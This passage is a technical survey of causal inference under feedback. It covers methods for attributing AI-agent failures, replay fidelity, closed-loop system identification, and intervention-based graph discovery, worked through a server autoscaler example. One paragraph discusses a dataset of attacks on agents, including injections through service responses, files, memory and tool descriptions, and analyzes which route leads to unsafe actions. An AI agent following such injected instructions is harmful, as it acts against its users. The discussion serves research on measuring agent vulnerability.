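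An early, irrelevant decision can also appear to matter when it is redrawn, because the model then remakes the later, decisive choice too. Shah's method therefore assigns blame to the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the failure rate. If two steps cause a failure only together, the method divides the blame using Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In a test where two of three steps jointly caused the failure, those two received 0.44 and 0.45, and the third received about zero. The sum was 0.909, compared with a correct total of 0.91.

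Shah validated Causal Agent Replay only on synthetic causal models with known answers. The method also measures total effects, so replacing a faulty lookup with a correct one would hardly change the order-lookup agent's failure rate unless the experimenter switched off the retries.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a corrected version instead of having the agent decide again. A language model proposes three corrections for each step of a failed run, and a step counts as responsible for the failure if any of its corrections leads to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

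For many of those repairs, a model predicted the outcome, because CausalFlow reruns the later steps only where a program can execute them, as in Python coding tasks. The researchers checked samples of repairs by hand on two web-browsing benchmarks and found that 86% and 91% were correct. The repair prompts also included the right answer. Removing it lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on one of these benchmarks, where the method's overall rate was 21.9%.

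DoVer splits the log of a failed run into attempts wherever the agent made a new plan, and proposes a cause of failure for each attempt. It then edits the plan or a message at that point and resumes the run from a saved checkpoint, three times per edit. The reruns succeeded 18% to 28% of the time on web-based tasks and 49% of the time on math problems. Between 29% and 67% of the proposed causes on web-based tasks remained undecided, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction.

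*Who&When Pro* (2026) starts from successful runs. It replays the beginning of a run exactly, inserts an error and lets the agent continue. The resulting benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the errors that turned a success into a failure. It therefore leaves out every error that the agent recovered from, so it can't be used to measure how often feedback hides a fault.

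Inserted errors may also be recognizable without tracing how they led to the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that reads the agent's reasoning at each step in isolation. On the two text-based systems in Who&When Pro that record reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole log, found it in 58.8% of runs from the second system.

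### When a restored run differs from the original

Restarting an agent in the middle of a run works only if the restored run matches the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined the main replay methods, including the four above, and found that none reported a measurement of how often restored runs matched the originals. They call such a measurement a replay certificate.

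They also object to labels that a person or a language model assigns by reading finished transcripts, because such labels can't show whether something caused a failure or only occurred alongside it. For example, one widely used list of failure types includes verification failures, which its creators report are also frequent in successful runs. Other methods define the decisive step as one whose correction would have changed the outcome, then have a model estimate from the log which step that was, without making the correction.

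Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrate the problem on a dataset of attacks against agents. About 85% of the unsafe actions came from attacks that arrived in a service's response, and the rest came from attacks through local files, memory or tool descriptions. But about 85% of the tasks also used service responses, so the high share of unsafe actions isn't evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to that route. After adjustment for the type of attack and behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show a difference in either direction.

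They propose a frozen-state test as the standard. An experimenter restores the environment and the running process to a point mid-run, changes only the history the agent sees, and lets the agent continue. The new history might correct earlier errors, add an error, replace the text with neutral material of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. They cite an experiment of the last kind by Chen and colleagues, in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a wrong claim when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

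This test measures the direct effect of the history, because everything else stays fixed. If an earlier error also damaged a file, correcting the history leaves the damage in place. To measure the error's total effect, the experimenter has to restart the run from a point before the error.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then checked whether restored runs match the original ones. They used 24 states of a benchmark in which tool calls fail at random. A fixed script containing the correct solution continued each run and retried failed steps, with at most ten attempts for each item it had to complete. They saved exact copies of the recorded state and restored them with the same random seed as the original run.

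| | 5% of tool calls fail | 20% of tool calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restored run differed from the original | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies differed from each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored run differed after the random-number position was also restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Final grade differed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved state omitted the current position in the random number sequence that determined which calls would fail. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so they agreed with each other even when they differed from the original. An experimenter who compared the copies only with each other, or compared only the final grades, would have concluded that the replay was exact.

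The constant grade looks like another case of feedback hiding a disturbance, with random tool failures as D, retries as O and errors in the final result as P. This is an inference, since Pakhomov and Nijkamp don't describe the retries as a controller. There was also no language model in the loop. The retry limit makes the constant grade unsurprising, because if each attempt needs one call and 20% of calls fail, the probability of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million. The original runs averaged 7.0 calls at the lower failure rate and 8.1 at the higher one, so, as in the order-lookup example, the tool failures affected the length of the runs but not their grades.

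The experiment doesn't show whether such differences would change what a language model does next. Exact replay may also be impossible with a model hosted by an outside company. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. Without exact replay, experimenters need many reruns with both the original and the changed history, because a single changed run might differ from the original by chance.

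## What can be recovered from logs alone

An engineer investigating a past slowdown has to work from the log, because they cannot replay the traffic and few operators would switch off a capacity controller during live service. If the log records the whole disturbance D, regressing latency on D and the controller's correction O gives the true effect of each. Real logs record only part of D, so the calculations below omit D entirely.

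### Three calculations on the server log

As before, P(t) = O(t) + D(t), and the controller corrects the whole error at each step. If the set point R can change, the controller's rule is

O(t+1) = O(t) + R(t) − P(t)

The engineer wants to know b, the effect of O on P, which is 1 on this server.

While R stays at zero, the obvious method is to regress P on O. The slope is

Cov(P, O) / Var(O) = (Var(O) + Cov(D, O)) / Var(O) = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01

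The regression fails because the missing D almost always pushes latency in the opposite direction to O. A real log would record the number of machines instead of O. If each machine cut latency by 5 milliseconds, the estimated cut would be 0.05 milliseconds, and the engineer might decide that extra machines are a waste of money.

The same two columns are enough to recover the controller's rule exactly. Regressing O(t+1) on O(t) and P(t) gives coefficients of 1 and −1 with no error. The missing disturbance does not distort these estimates, because it affects the controller only through P, which is in the log.

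To find b, the engineer needs the set point to move. Suppose operators sometimes change the latency target for reasons unrelated to load, such as a new contract, and the log records the target. Since P = bO + D,

Cov(R, P) = b × Cov(R, O) + Cov(R, D)

The last term is zero if R is independent of D, so b = Cov(R, P) / Cov(R, O). On the server, O(t) = R(t−1) − D(t−1) and P(t) = R(t−1) + D(t) − D(t−1). Raising R by 1 therefore raises both O and P by 1 a step later, and the ratio is 1. If the log records the number of machines, raising the target by 100 milliseconds might lead the controller to remove 20 machines. Latency then rises by 100 milliseconds, so each machine lowers latency by 5 milliseconds.

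Statisticians call R an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects P only through O and is unrelated to the other causes of P. Kennaway's published correlations for his simulation with a varying set point give a ratio of about 0.97, while regressing P on O in the same simulation gives 0.50.

The ratio is imprecise if the target varies little. When load typically shifts latency by 100 milliseconds and the target varies by 10, even 10,000 independent rows leave a standard error of about 0.1. The problem is worse if operators relax the target during busy periods, because R is then correlated with D. If the two vary by the same amount and their correlation is 0.5, the ratio is about 2 instead of 1.

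Once b is known, the engineer can compute the disturbance in every row as D = P − bO. Comparing D with request counts or hardware alerts can then show what has been disturbing latency, even though latency itself is nearly flat. Potential actions similarly recover a slow server's speed from balanced queues by combining columns that show little on their own.

### When a log identifies a controlled system

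Control engineers call this problem closed-loop system identification, which means estimating how a process responds to its inputs from data recorded while a controller is running. In *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) surveyed the early work and explained why some common methods estimate the inverse of the controller instead of the process.

A proportional controller with gain k and a constant set point of zero follows the rule O = −kP, so P = −O/k in every row of the log. Regressing P on O therefore gives a slope of −1/k with a perfect fit. If the gain is 2, an engineer who reads the slope as the effect of O on P would get −0.5, which has the wrong sign, and more data would not change it.

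If the set point varies independently of the disturbance, the slope becomes an average of the true effect and the controller's inverse, weighted by the variances of R and D:

slope = (Var(R) × 1 + Var(D) × (−1/k)) / (Var(R) + Var(D))

| Variance of R divided by variance of D | Slope of P on O, for k = 2 | Ratio of R's effects on P and O |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | undefined |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1 |
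| 100 | 0.99 | 1 |

Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* derives the same kind of mixture for spectral analysis, which estimates a system's response separately at each frequency. The usual error bars don't reveal the resulting error. In Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), spectral analysis of 10,000 rows from a controlled system produces a peak that the real system doesn't have, with a narrow confidence interval around it.

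Adding past values to the regression does not always help. Suppose 90% of any excess in a queue would normally remain a minute later, and the controller removes a further amount equal to half the current excess. The log shows 40% remaining, but it would show the same if 40% normally remained and the controller's action had no effect. Gustavsson and colleagues show that knowing the controller's gain doesn't resolve this ambiguity, though knowing that 90% would normally remain would resolve it.

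Changing the controller also makes it possible to separate the effect of the action from how the queue would change without it. If an update lowers the gain from 0.5 to 0.2, the log shows 70% of the queue remaining instead of 40%. Lowering the gain by 0.3 raised the remaining fraction by 0.3, so each unit of action removes one unit of queue, and 90% would remain without any action. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different controllers are enough for a process with one input and one output. A process with three inputs and one output needs at least four. An operator who records when the autoscaler's settings changed may already have the necessary data, as long as the server itself stayed the same.

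Random noise in the controller's output works like a varying set point. If machines sometimes fail to start for reasons unrelated to load, O differs from the value the controller's rule gives, and the engineer, who knows the rule, can calculate each difference.

Delays help because they separate the two directions of influence in time. If a new machine needs a minute to start, the decision to add it can't affect latency during that minute, but latency can affect the decision immediately. In *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, Shardt and Huang note that routine data without set-point changes can identify a process only if the delay is long enough or the sampling fast enough. They simulated a heated tank with a delay of 30 seconds and a time constant, which measures how slowly the tank responds, of 200 seconds. With a single step in the set point, the estimated time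 constant had a standard deviation of about 5.5 seconds. Without the step, the standard deviation was 90 seconds, even after they discarded estimates above 400. Routine data gave accurate estimates only when the sampling interval was at most 30 seconds, compared with about 50 when the set point changed.

A more complex controller can also make up for a constant set point. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* (Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, 2009) derives conditions on the controller's complexity and shows that an engineer need not vary every set point in a system with several.

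With the server's integral controller, however, the log fits any value of b, because R is constant and D is missing. If b were 0.5 and the disturbance were D(t) − 0.5D(t−1), every value of P and O would be the same. Only outside knowledge of how load varies could rule this out. More generally, Gustavsson and colleagues note that nobody can test afterwards, from the data alone, whether an experiment identified the system.

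Enqvist distinguishes three approaches to estimation, including the direct and joint approaches. The direct approach predicts P from O and past values and ignores the feedback. It works with any controller and is the most accurate if the data are informative and the model describes the disturbance well, but a poor disturbance model biases the result. The joint approach treats P and O as two responses to R, as in the ratio above. It works with a cruder disturbance model but requires a log of the set point.

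The indirect approach measures only R's effect on P and uses the known controller to solve for b. If the proportional gain is 2 and the measured effect is 2/3, then 2b/(1 + 2b) = 2/3, so b = 1. Under integral control, however, P settles at R whatever the value of b, so this approach can estimate b only from the brief period before the system settles, which many logs don't include.

### Sampling and averaging

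The controller's rule is easy to recover from a log with one row per step, but not from a coarser one. The table shows the results of regressing O on the previous row's O and P when R is constant.

| Log | Coefficient on previous O | Coefficient on previous P |
|---|---|---|
| One row per step | 1 | −1 |
| One row every 60 steps | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Averages over 60 steps | 0.69 | −23 |

In the second row, a controller that corrects the whole error at once appears slow. The coefficients in the third row differ from the 1 and −60 that an engineer might expect from 60 corrections per interval, because each average of O mixes values from before and after most of these corrections. If the log stored the first value of O in each interval together with the average of P, the rule would again be exact, with O changing by −60 times the average of P from one log row to the next.

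Averaging distorts the set-point ratio less. P = bO + D is linear, so the averages obey the same equation. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) proves a related result for averages over independent samples, where only linear relations are sure to be preserved. On a real server, latency tends to rise steeply near capacity, so the ratio would at best describe a typical effect.

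Coarse logs also cause errors in general discovery algorithms. According to *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a guide to causal discovery in time series, modest downsampling can make effects easier to detect by smoothing out noise. But if the sampling interval is longer than the delay between cause and effect, the two appear simultaneous and algorithms may get the direction wrong. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) cites a 1976 result by Tiao and Wei that averaging can make a one-way effect look like feedback, so a loop found in hourly averages may not exist in the system itself.

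Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, found that both classical and recent methods are sensitive to the sampling rate and to how far back they look. *RnR* (2025) includes the missing time steps in its search for a graph, which is one way to handle this sensitivity. It outperformed existing methods on simulated brain-imaging data, but those simulations provide little evidence of how it would perform on logs from a controller that has already removed the correlations.

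### Weaker versions of faithfulness

Conservative PC is a variant of PC that leaves an edge undirected when the tests conflict. It needs only adjacency-faithfulness, the assumption that directly connected variables are dependent given any set of other variables. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* reports that conservative PC ran almost as fast as PC in simulations and was more accurate at moderate sample sizes, even when faithfulness held. The extra tests also protect against dependences too weak to detect.

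Conservative PC doesn't help with Kennaway's first example, where PC returns the wrong graph, P → D ← O, from a long log because P and O are uncorrelated. Conservative PC also checks whether P and O are independent given D. They aren't, so it confirms the collider and returns the same graph.

Triangle-faithfulness is weaker still. It applies only to three variables that are all directly connected, X, Y and Z, and requires that the path through Y not cancel the direct connection between X and Z. Formally, X and Z must be dependent given every set that excludes Y if Y is not a collider on that path, and given every set that includes Y if it is. Zhang and Spirtes prove that if triangle-faithfulness holds, every other failure of faithfulness is detectable in principle. Their proof assumes the Markov condition and minimality, the condition that removing any arrow from the true graph would violate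 the Markov condition.

They apply this result to a thermostat. Turning on the furnace now has no effect on the temperature much later, which violates faithfulness, but they classify the violation as detectable because it doesn't break triangle-faithfulness. An integral controller is harder to handle because each output depends on the previous one. O(t) affects O(t+1) both directly and through P(t), so the three variables form a triangle. On the server, the two effects are 1 and −1, so they cancel.

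Kennaway tested triangle-faithfulness on his own loops, although the condition was designed for graphs without cycles. In his second example, P affects the error E, E affects O, and O affects P. The condition requires twelve correlations among these variables to be nonzero, but six of them are zero. He takes the data from each of his systems to be faithful to some wrong graph, so he concludes that the failure is undetectable.

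That is true of his first example when the log is long enough to show the weak correlation between D and P, but not of his second. According to his rounded figures, E is uncorrelated with every other variable, so a faithful graph must leave it unconnected. But E = R − P, so E and R have a partial correlation of 1 given P, and an unconnected variable must stay independent of the others whichever variables are conditioned on. No graph is faithful to both facts, so an analyst who tested that partial correlation would see that something was wrong.

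For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Spirtes and Zhang later proposed k-triangle-faithfulness, which requires the relevant correlations in a triangle to be at least k times as large as the direct effect. This allows weak correlations only when the effect is also weak, which is enough to guarantee accurate estimates of effects from a large enough log. In the router example, the direct effect was 0.45 and the correlation was 0.045, so the assumption holds only if k is below about 0.1. A good controller produces a strong effect with almost no correlation, which this assumption excludes.

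Another approach looks for the graph with the fewest arrows that satisfies the Markov condition. Raskutti and Uhler's sparsest permutation algorithm builds a graph for every possible ordering of the variables. It draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if they are dependent given all the other variables that come before the later one. It then keeps the graph with the fewest arrows. Its guarantee requires only that every graph that satisfies the Markov condition with as few arrows as the true graph be Markov equivalent to the true graph.

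Searching for the graph with the fewest arrows solves the full thrombosis example, where PC draws a false collider, because the only graphs with four arrows that fit the data are equivalent to the true one. But the search picks the wrong graph in the router example, where the true graph has three arrows and X → M ← Y has two. It would also pick the wrong graph in Kennaway's first example.

### Checks that need no known graph

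Engineers can test a learned graph without knowing the true one by checking whether the independences it implies hold in the log. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a common method.

Checking a graph's implied independencies against the data works on a short server log that includes the disturbance. On such a log, PC usually connects only O and D, so its graph implies that P and D are independent given O, although their partial correlation given O is 1. Even in Kennaway's third example, where part of the disturbance is unlogged, roughly 400 independent rows are enough to detect the partial correlation of about 0.14.

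With more data, this test can miss the mistake. In the server example, if the log is long enough to show the weak correlations, PC connects all three variables, and that graph implies no independence for an engineer to check. In Kennaway's first example, PC returns P → D ← O when the log is long. That graph implies only that P and O are independent, and it passes the test because their correlation is practically zero.

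Faller and colleagues propose a different check, which runs the same algorithm on different subsets of the log's columns and compares the resulting graphs. If the graphs contradict each other, at least one of the algorithm's assumptions is false or the log is too short.

From three columns of the router's log, PC returns X → M ← Y. When the log also includes the token rate, PC returns a chain in which M is not a collider. The two graphs contradict each other, so the check detects the cancellation. On the server, PC's graph of P, O and D agrees with its graphs of each pair, so the check detects no problem.

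Faller and colleagues tested whether contradictions predict errors by simulating 100 datasets that met the assumptions of RCD, an algorithm related to LiNGAM that allows hidden causes. They counted a graph's errors by its structural Hamming distance, the number of edges that would have to be added, removed or changed to match the true graph. The partial correlation between the contradiction score and the number of errors was 0.52, controlling for how densely connected the true graph was. When they used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they chose the better one in 68% of datasets and the worse one in 28%.

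A good score cannot confirm that a graph is correct, and Faller and colleagues give no threshold for an acceptable score. The method also assumes that the rows are independent and come from a single graph without cycles, though that graph may have hidden variables. A controller's log, however, has rows that depend on one another and a feedback loop.

### Evidence from a controlled machine

Few public datasets contain both logs from a real controller and a trustworthy causal graph. *Enabling Joint Benchmarking of Automated Root Cause Analysis and Causal Discovery* (Mehling, Pieper and colleagues, 2026) presents one, causRCA. It has 170 recordings of an industrial lathe in normal production and 100 of simulated faults, in which the same type of physical controller ran a virtual copy of the machine. Experts drew the causal graph, which has 104 arrows connecting 92 variables and alarms.

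The researchers ran four discovery algorithms and compared the results with the experts' graph. The F1 score in the table combines the share of an algorithm's arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it finds, and a perfect graph scores 1. A graph with no arrows would have a distance equal to the number of true arrows.

| Part of the machine | True arrows | F1 of PC | Distance of PC | Distance of PCMCI |
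|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant | 10 | 0.29 | 14 | 14 |
| Hydraulics | 18 | 0.40 | 13 | 37 |
| Probe | 15 | 0.37 | 10 | 26 |
| Whole machine | 104 | 0.15 | 99 | 264 |

PC and FCI both did worse than an empty graph would have on the coolant system, and only slightly better on the whole machine. FCI produced the same scores as PC.

Mehling and colleagues also used the graphs to diagnose the simulated faults. Their method uses a graph to select the variables that could have caused the active alarms, then ranks them by how recently they changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rankings averaged 0.78 across the three subsystems with the experts' graph, 0.57 with PC's graphs, and 0.60 without a graph. The graphs that PC learned therefore did not improve diagnosis on average, although the researchers conclude that even imperfect learned graphs improve it considerably.

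We can't confidently attribute the poor scores to feedback. Mehling and colleagues attribute them to the large number of variables and the algorithms' default settings, and they had no recordings without the controller for comparison. A lathe's controller also does much besides holding quantities steady, such as running programs and raising alarms, so many of the missed arrows may not involve a control loop.

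## Interventions that expose controlled connections

An engineer who can experiment on a controlled system does not have to rely on its log, but changing one variable can be as misleading as only observing the system.

### Why one intervention can mislead

If an engineer sends extra test traffic to the model server while its controller is running, the controller soon returns latency to its target, so the experiment appears to confirm that load has no effect on latency.

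Forcing latency to a chosen value doesn't work well either. If the engineer delays every reply by 100 milliseconds, the controller adds machines until latency is back on target. To keep latency 100 milliseconds too high, the engineer would have to lengthen the delay as fast as the controller compensates. If each machine removes 5 milliseconds, the controller would add another 20 machines at every step until it ran out. Kennaway describes this dilemma for controlled variables in general. An intervention that doesn't overpower the controller is just another disturbance, but overpowering it puts the system into a state unlike its normal operation.

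In Kennaway's example, a candle placed next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the furnace cuts back until the thermostat returns to its set temperature. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might conclude that candles cool rooms. The same thing can happen with servers if the controller reads latency from a single test client. When a fault adds 50 milliseconds to that client's latency, the controller adds ten machines to bring it back to its target, and all other clients get their replies 50 milliseconds sooner than before.

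The size of the controller's reaction is also easy to misread. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, argues that when psychologists vary a stimulus and measure a response, they may be measuring the environment instead of the person. A cyclist who brakes for a pedestrian squeezes harder on a wet road and so appears more responsive, although only the road has changed. On the server, if latency rises by 100 milliseconds, the controller adds 20 machines if each one removes 5 milliseconds, but 10 if each removes 10. Any integral controller that keeps the loop stable ends up adding the same number, so that number does not reveal the controller's gain.

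For the Watt governor, Weinberger lists only the workload, gravity and the length of the arms as suitable for intervention, because they are outside the loop. On the server, the load and the latency target are also outside the loop. Changing them shows how the server behaves while the controller is working. To measure the direct effect of load on latency, an engineer usually has to break the loop.

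### The test for the controlled variable

An experiment in which nothing seems to happen can reveal a controller, provided the experimenter knows that something should have happened. This is the idea behind the test for the controlled variable, a procedure from William Powers, who developed a theory of behavior as the control of perceptions. Powers (1995), in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*, describes the test for living things, but it also works on a server:

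1. **Predict the effect of a disturbance.** With the number of machines fixed, a load test shows that a certain amount of extra traffic raises latency by 100 milliseconds.
2. **Apply the disturbance and compare.** Powers looks for an effect at least ten times smaller than predicted. With the controller running, latency is 100 milliseconds too high for one step and on target for the next 59, which averages 1.7 milliseconds.
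3. **Find out what moved instead.** The number of machines has risen by 20. At 5 milliseconds each, they account for the missing 100.
4. **Block the controller's view of the variable and repeat.** The engineer feeds the controller a constant reading equal to the target. The same traffic now raises latency by 100 milliseconds, and the number of machines stays the same.

If the number of machines still rises in the last step, the controller must be responding to something else, such as queue length. The engineer can check this with a disturbance that affects only latency or only queue length. For example, a slower network connection raises latency without lengthening the queue, so if latency stays high, the controller is not regulating it.

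Hiding the controlled variable from the controller also helps to distinguish feedback from path cancellation. The router that sends longer prompts to faster machines keeps latency unchanged as prompt length and machine speed rise, as a feedback controller would. But it reads prompt length and never measures latency, so hiding latency from it changes nothing.

The test needs a hypothesis about which variable is controlled. For example, Marken suggests that a beaver may build dams to keep the noise of flowing water at zero. An experimenter could play the sound of water through a loudspeaker, and if the beaver piled material around it until the noise stopped, noise might be the controlled variable. The experimenter would then try other disturbances that should affect the noise. Even if the beaver opposed them all, the conclusion would be tentative. Marken adds that nobody had systematically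 tested dam building this way.

Kennaway warns that the disturbance must be small and slow enough for the controller to handle. If the server has only ten spare machines, a disturbance of 100 milliseconds leaves latency 50 milliseconds too high. Speed matters even more. If the effect of the test traffic alternates at every step between 100 milliseconds above and 100 milliseconds below its usual level, latency swings by 200 milliseconds in each direction, because every correction arrives just as the disturbance reverses. An engineer would probably conclude that latency has no controller.

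### Interventional faithfulness

Algorithms that learn a whole graph from experiments need a general assumption about what interventions reveal. *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions* (Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou, 2024) proposes interventional faithfulness. Under this assumption, intervening on one variable changes the distribution of another by more than a chosen threshold if and only if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. The paper's algorithm, Intersort, looks for an ordering of the variables in which the measured changes run from earlier variables to later ones. It beat PC and three other methods in almost all simulated settings.

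Chevalley and colleagues prove that, if the threshold is zero, linear systems with randomly drawn coefficients satisfy the assumption with probability one. This is the same measure-zero argument used to defend ordinary faithfulness, and it is just as weak for a system that someone has tuned. In the router example, intervening on prompt length (X) leaves latency (Y) unchanged, because the direct effect and the effect through machine speed (M) cancel.

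They also analyze a weaker assumption, that an intervention on a variable has a detectable effect on its direct children but not necessarily on its more distant descendants, and write that it covers canceling paths. It covers the full thrombosis example, where both routes from the pill to thrombosis run through an intermediate variable, but not the router, because latency is a direct child of prompt length.

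Intersort would still order the router's variables correctly, because X changes M and M changes Y. The ordering does not show whether X also affects Y directly.

### Most immediate children

Mazaheri and colleagues found a condition that allows paths to cancel. They call a variable's child "most immediate" if the arrow between them is the only path from the variable to that child. In the router example, M is a most immediate child of X, but Y is not, because a second path from X to Y runs through M. Every variable with children has at least one most immediate child, the first in the causal order, because any other path to that child would have to pass through an earlier one.

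Intervention-immediacy faithfulness requires an intervention on a variable to change its most immediate children, but not necessarily its other descendants. This requirement also applies when the experimenter holds other variables fixed. For example, fixing M cuts the path from X to Y through M, so Y becomes a most immediate child of X and must change when the experimenter intervenes on X.

For a linear system in which experimenters compare averages, the condition means that no single coefficient is too close to zero. Weak arrows are still common. If a graph has 25 arrows with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, there is a 79% chance that at least one is smaller than 0.06 in magnitude. But an experimenter can often detect a weak arrow by making a larger change to its cause, which someone with only a log cannot do.

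In the first stage, the algorithm intervenes on each variable alone and draws an arrow from it to every variable that changes. It then adds an arrow wherever a chain of arrows leads from one variable to another. In the second stage, it tests each arrow by changing only the source while holding the target's other possible parents fixed, and deletes the arrow if the target does not change.

Here is the algorithm applied to the router:

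| Experiment | Change in M | Change in Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise X by 1 | +0.8 | 0 | draw X → M |
| Raise M by 1 | +1 | −0.5 | draw M → Y, then add X → Y to complete the chain |
| Raise Y by 1 | 0 | +1 | draw nothing |
| Hold M fixed, raise X by 1 | 0 | +0.4 | keep X → Y |
| Hold X fixed, raise M by 1 | +1 | −0.5 | keep M → Y |

The arrow from X to M needs no further test because M has no other possible parent. The algorithm recovers the true graph, including the arrow from X to Y that PC deletes. If prompt length affected latency only through machine speed, latency would not have changed in the fourth experiment, and the algorithm would have removed that arrow. Researchers use a similar method when they freeze a neural network's later layers to measure a component's direct effect.

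The interventions have to be "hard", meaning that they cut a variable off from its usual causes. If the engineer only added one unit of speed to whatever machine the router picks, raising X would still raise M by 0.8, and the two effects on latency would still cancel.

### The number and size of the experiments

For n variables, the algorithm needs n interventions on single variables and at most one further test for each possible arrow. With ten variables, that is 10 interventions and up to 45 tests. Each test compares two experimental conditions, and some may require the experimenter to control nine variables at once.

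A second version of the algorithm reduces the number of variables that must be controlled at once by looking for the smallest set that blocks every indirect path. If load affected latency only through queue length and cache misses, an engineer would need to control only three variables, holding those two fixed while varying the load. When the experimenter can't control enough variables at once, the algorithm may keep false arrows, but it never deletes a real one if its assumptions hold.

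Interventions on one variable at a time cannot distinguish the chain X → M → Y from the same chain with an extra arrow from X to Y. Mazaheri and colleagues suggest telling the two apart with an independence test on ordinary data. In the router's log, X and Y are dependent given M, so the test would support keeping the extra arrow. An engineer who can't hold the machine's speed constant could therefore find the true graph by combining the log with three simple experiments.

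Mazaheri and colleagues ran simulations on 30 random graphs, each with ten variables and about 25 directed edges. Each method received 1,000 rows of ordinary data and 1,000 rows for each single-variable intervention. They compared their algorithm with PC, using the interventions only to direct PC's edges, and with IGSP, which combines interventions with independence tests.

With coefficients between −1 and 1, the methods made similar numbers of errors when each intervention shifted a variable by one standard deviation of the noise. When the shift was at least five standard deviations, the new algorithm beat both alternatives even if it could control only two variables at once. With a shift of ten standard deviations and no limit on how many variables it could control at once, it made about four errors per graph.

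The difference was larger with coefficients between −0.1 and 0.1. PC and IGSP made 15 to 19 errors at every shift, while the new algorithm made about six at a shift of five and four to five at a shift of ten. This is mostly a test of weak effects, although Mazaheri and colleagues present it as a test of path cancellation. A path through one intermediate variable has a strength of at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in these graphs, so it can cancel only a very weak direct effect. Unlike PC and IGSP, the new algorithm could also request extra experiments on several variables. The researchers had no real dataset with enough interventions of this kind to test the algorithm on.

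### Loops and hidden causes

The algorithm's guarantees assume that the graph has no cycles and that no common cause is missing from the data. The controlled server violates the first assumption. Interventions show that latency and the controller's correction affect each other, so the second stage has no causal order to follow.

The individual tests still give the right results if the engineer chooses them by hand. Extra load raises latency when the number of machines is fixed, so the engineer keeps the arrow from D to P. Extra load does not change the number of machines when the controller's reading is fixed, so the engineer removes the arrow from D to O.

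Unrolling the loop in time removes the cycle. Each step has its own load, latency and correction, and a burst of traffic that lasts one step raises latency in that step by the full 100 milliseconds. The direct arrow is the only path from load to latency within the step, so the engineer can detect it without freezing the controller. Other connections stay hidden because their effects still cancel. If the engineer removes 20 machines for one step, latency rises by 100 milliseconds and the controller puts all 20 back, so the correction at the next step is the same as it would have been without the removal. To detect that each correction builds on the previous one, the engineer has to hold the controller's reading fixed during that step. The algorithm includes this test, so it can handle an unrolled integral controller in principle.

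The engineer would need to intervene and record data as fast as the controller acts. If the controller acts several times between rows, latency and correction affect each other within a single row, which creates a cycle again. The number of interventions and tests also grows quickly with the number of steps. Three variables over 60 steps count as 180 separate variables and require up to 16,290 interventions and tests. If the system follows the same rules at every step, two successive steps are enough, which reduces the total to 21.

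Other methods allow both cycles and hidden causes but assume all effects are linear. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, combine the results of several experiments. For every ordered pair of variables, their method needs at least one experiment that sets the first and leaves the second free. For three variables, intervening on each one alone is enough.

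Suppose the server has a proportional controller with a gain of 2. An extra 90 milliseconds of load raises latency by 30 and changes the correction by −60. In separate experiments, the engineer finds that each millisecond of correction changes latency by 1, and that each millisecond of measured latency changes the correction by −2. If d is the direct effect of load on latency and a is its direct effect on the correction, then:

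30 = 90d + (−60 × 1), so d = 1

−60 = 90a + (30 × −2), so a = 0

The engineer recovers the true graph without controlling two variables at once. But the calculation works only if the system settles in every experiment, and an integral controller never settles if someone holds its reading away from the target.

*backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) uses interventions that add a random shift to a variable without cutting it off from its causes. It compares how the variables vary together under different conditions, and the experimenter doesn't need to know where the shifts acted or how strong they were. The method requires at least three conditions, one of which can be normal operation. On the server, the others might be a day with random bursts of extra traffic and a day with random changes to the number of machines. The method uses equilibrium data, so on a server with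 integral control it would at best describe how the system settles.

Both methods assume that the columns of the data are the causal variables themselves. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) proves that if each column is an unknown mixture of several underlying variables, shifts of known size alone can't separate the mixing from the causal effects. A log that recorded only "health scores" combining latency, load and errors could have this problem.

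### Three ways to intervene on a live loop

An engineer can freeze the controller's output, change its set point, or open the loop by feeding it chosen readings. The table compares these interventions on the server.

| Intervention | What it identifies | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the loop at the sensor | the controller's rule | access to the controller's input | the controller acts on false readings |
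| Freeze the number of machines | the direct effect of load on latency | enough spare machines for a surge | nothing corrects a surge or a fault |
| Change the latency target | the effect of extra machines on latency | a longer experiment | latency moves with the target |

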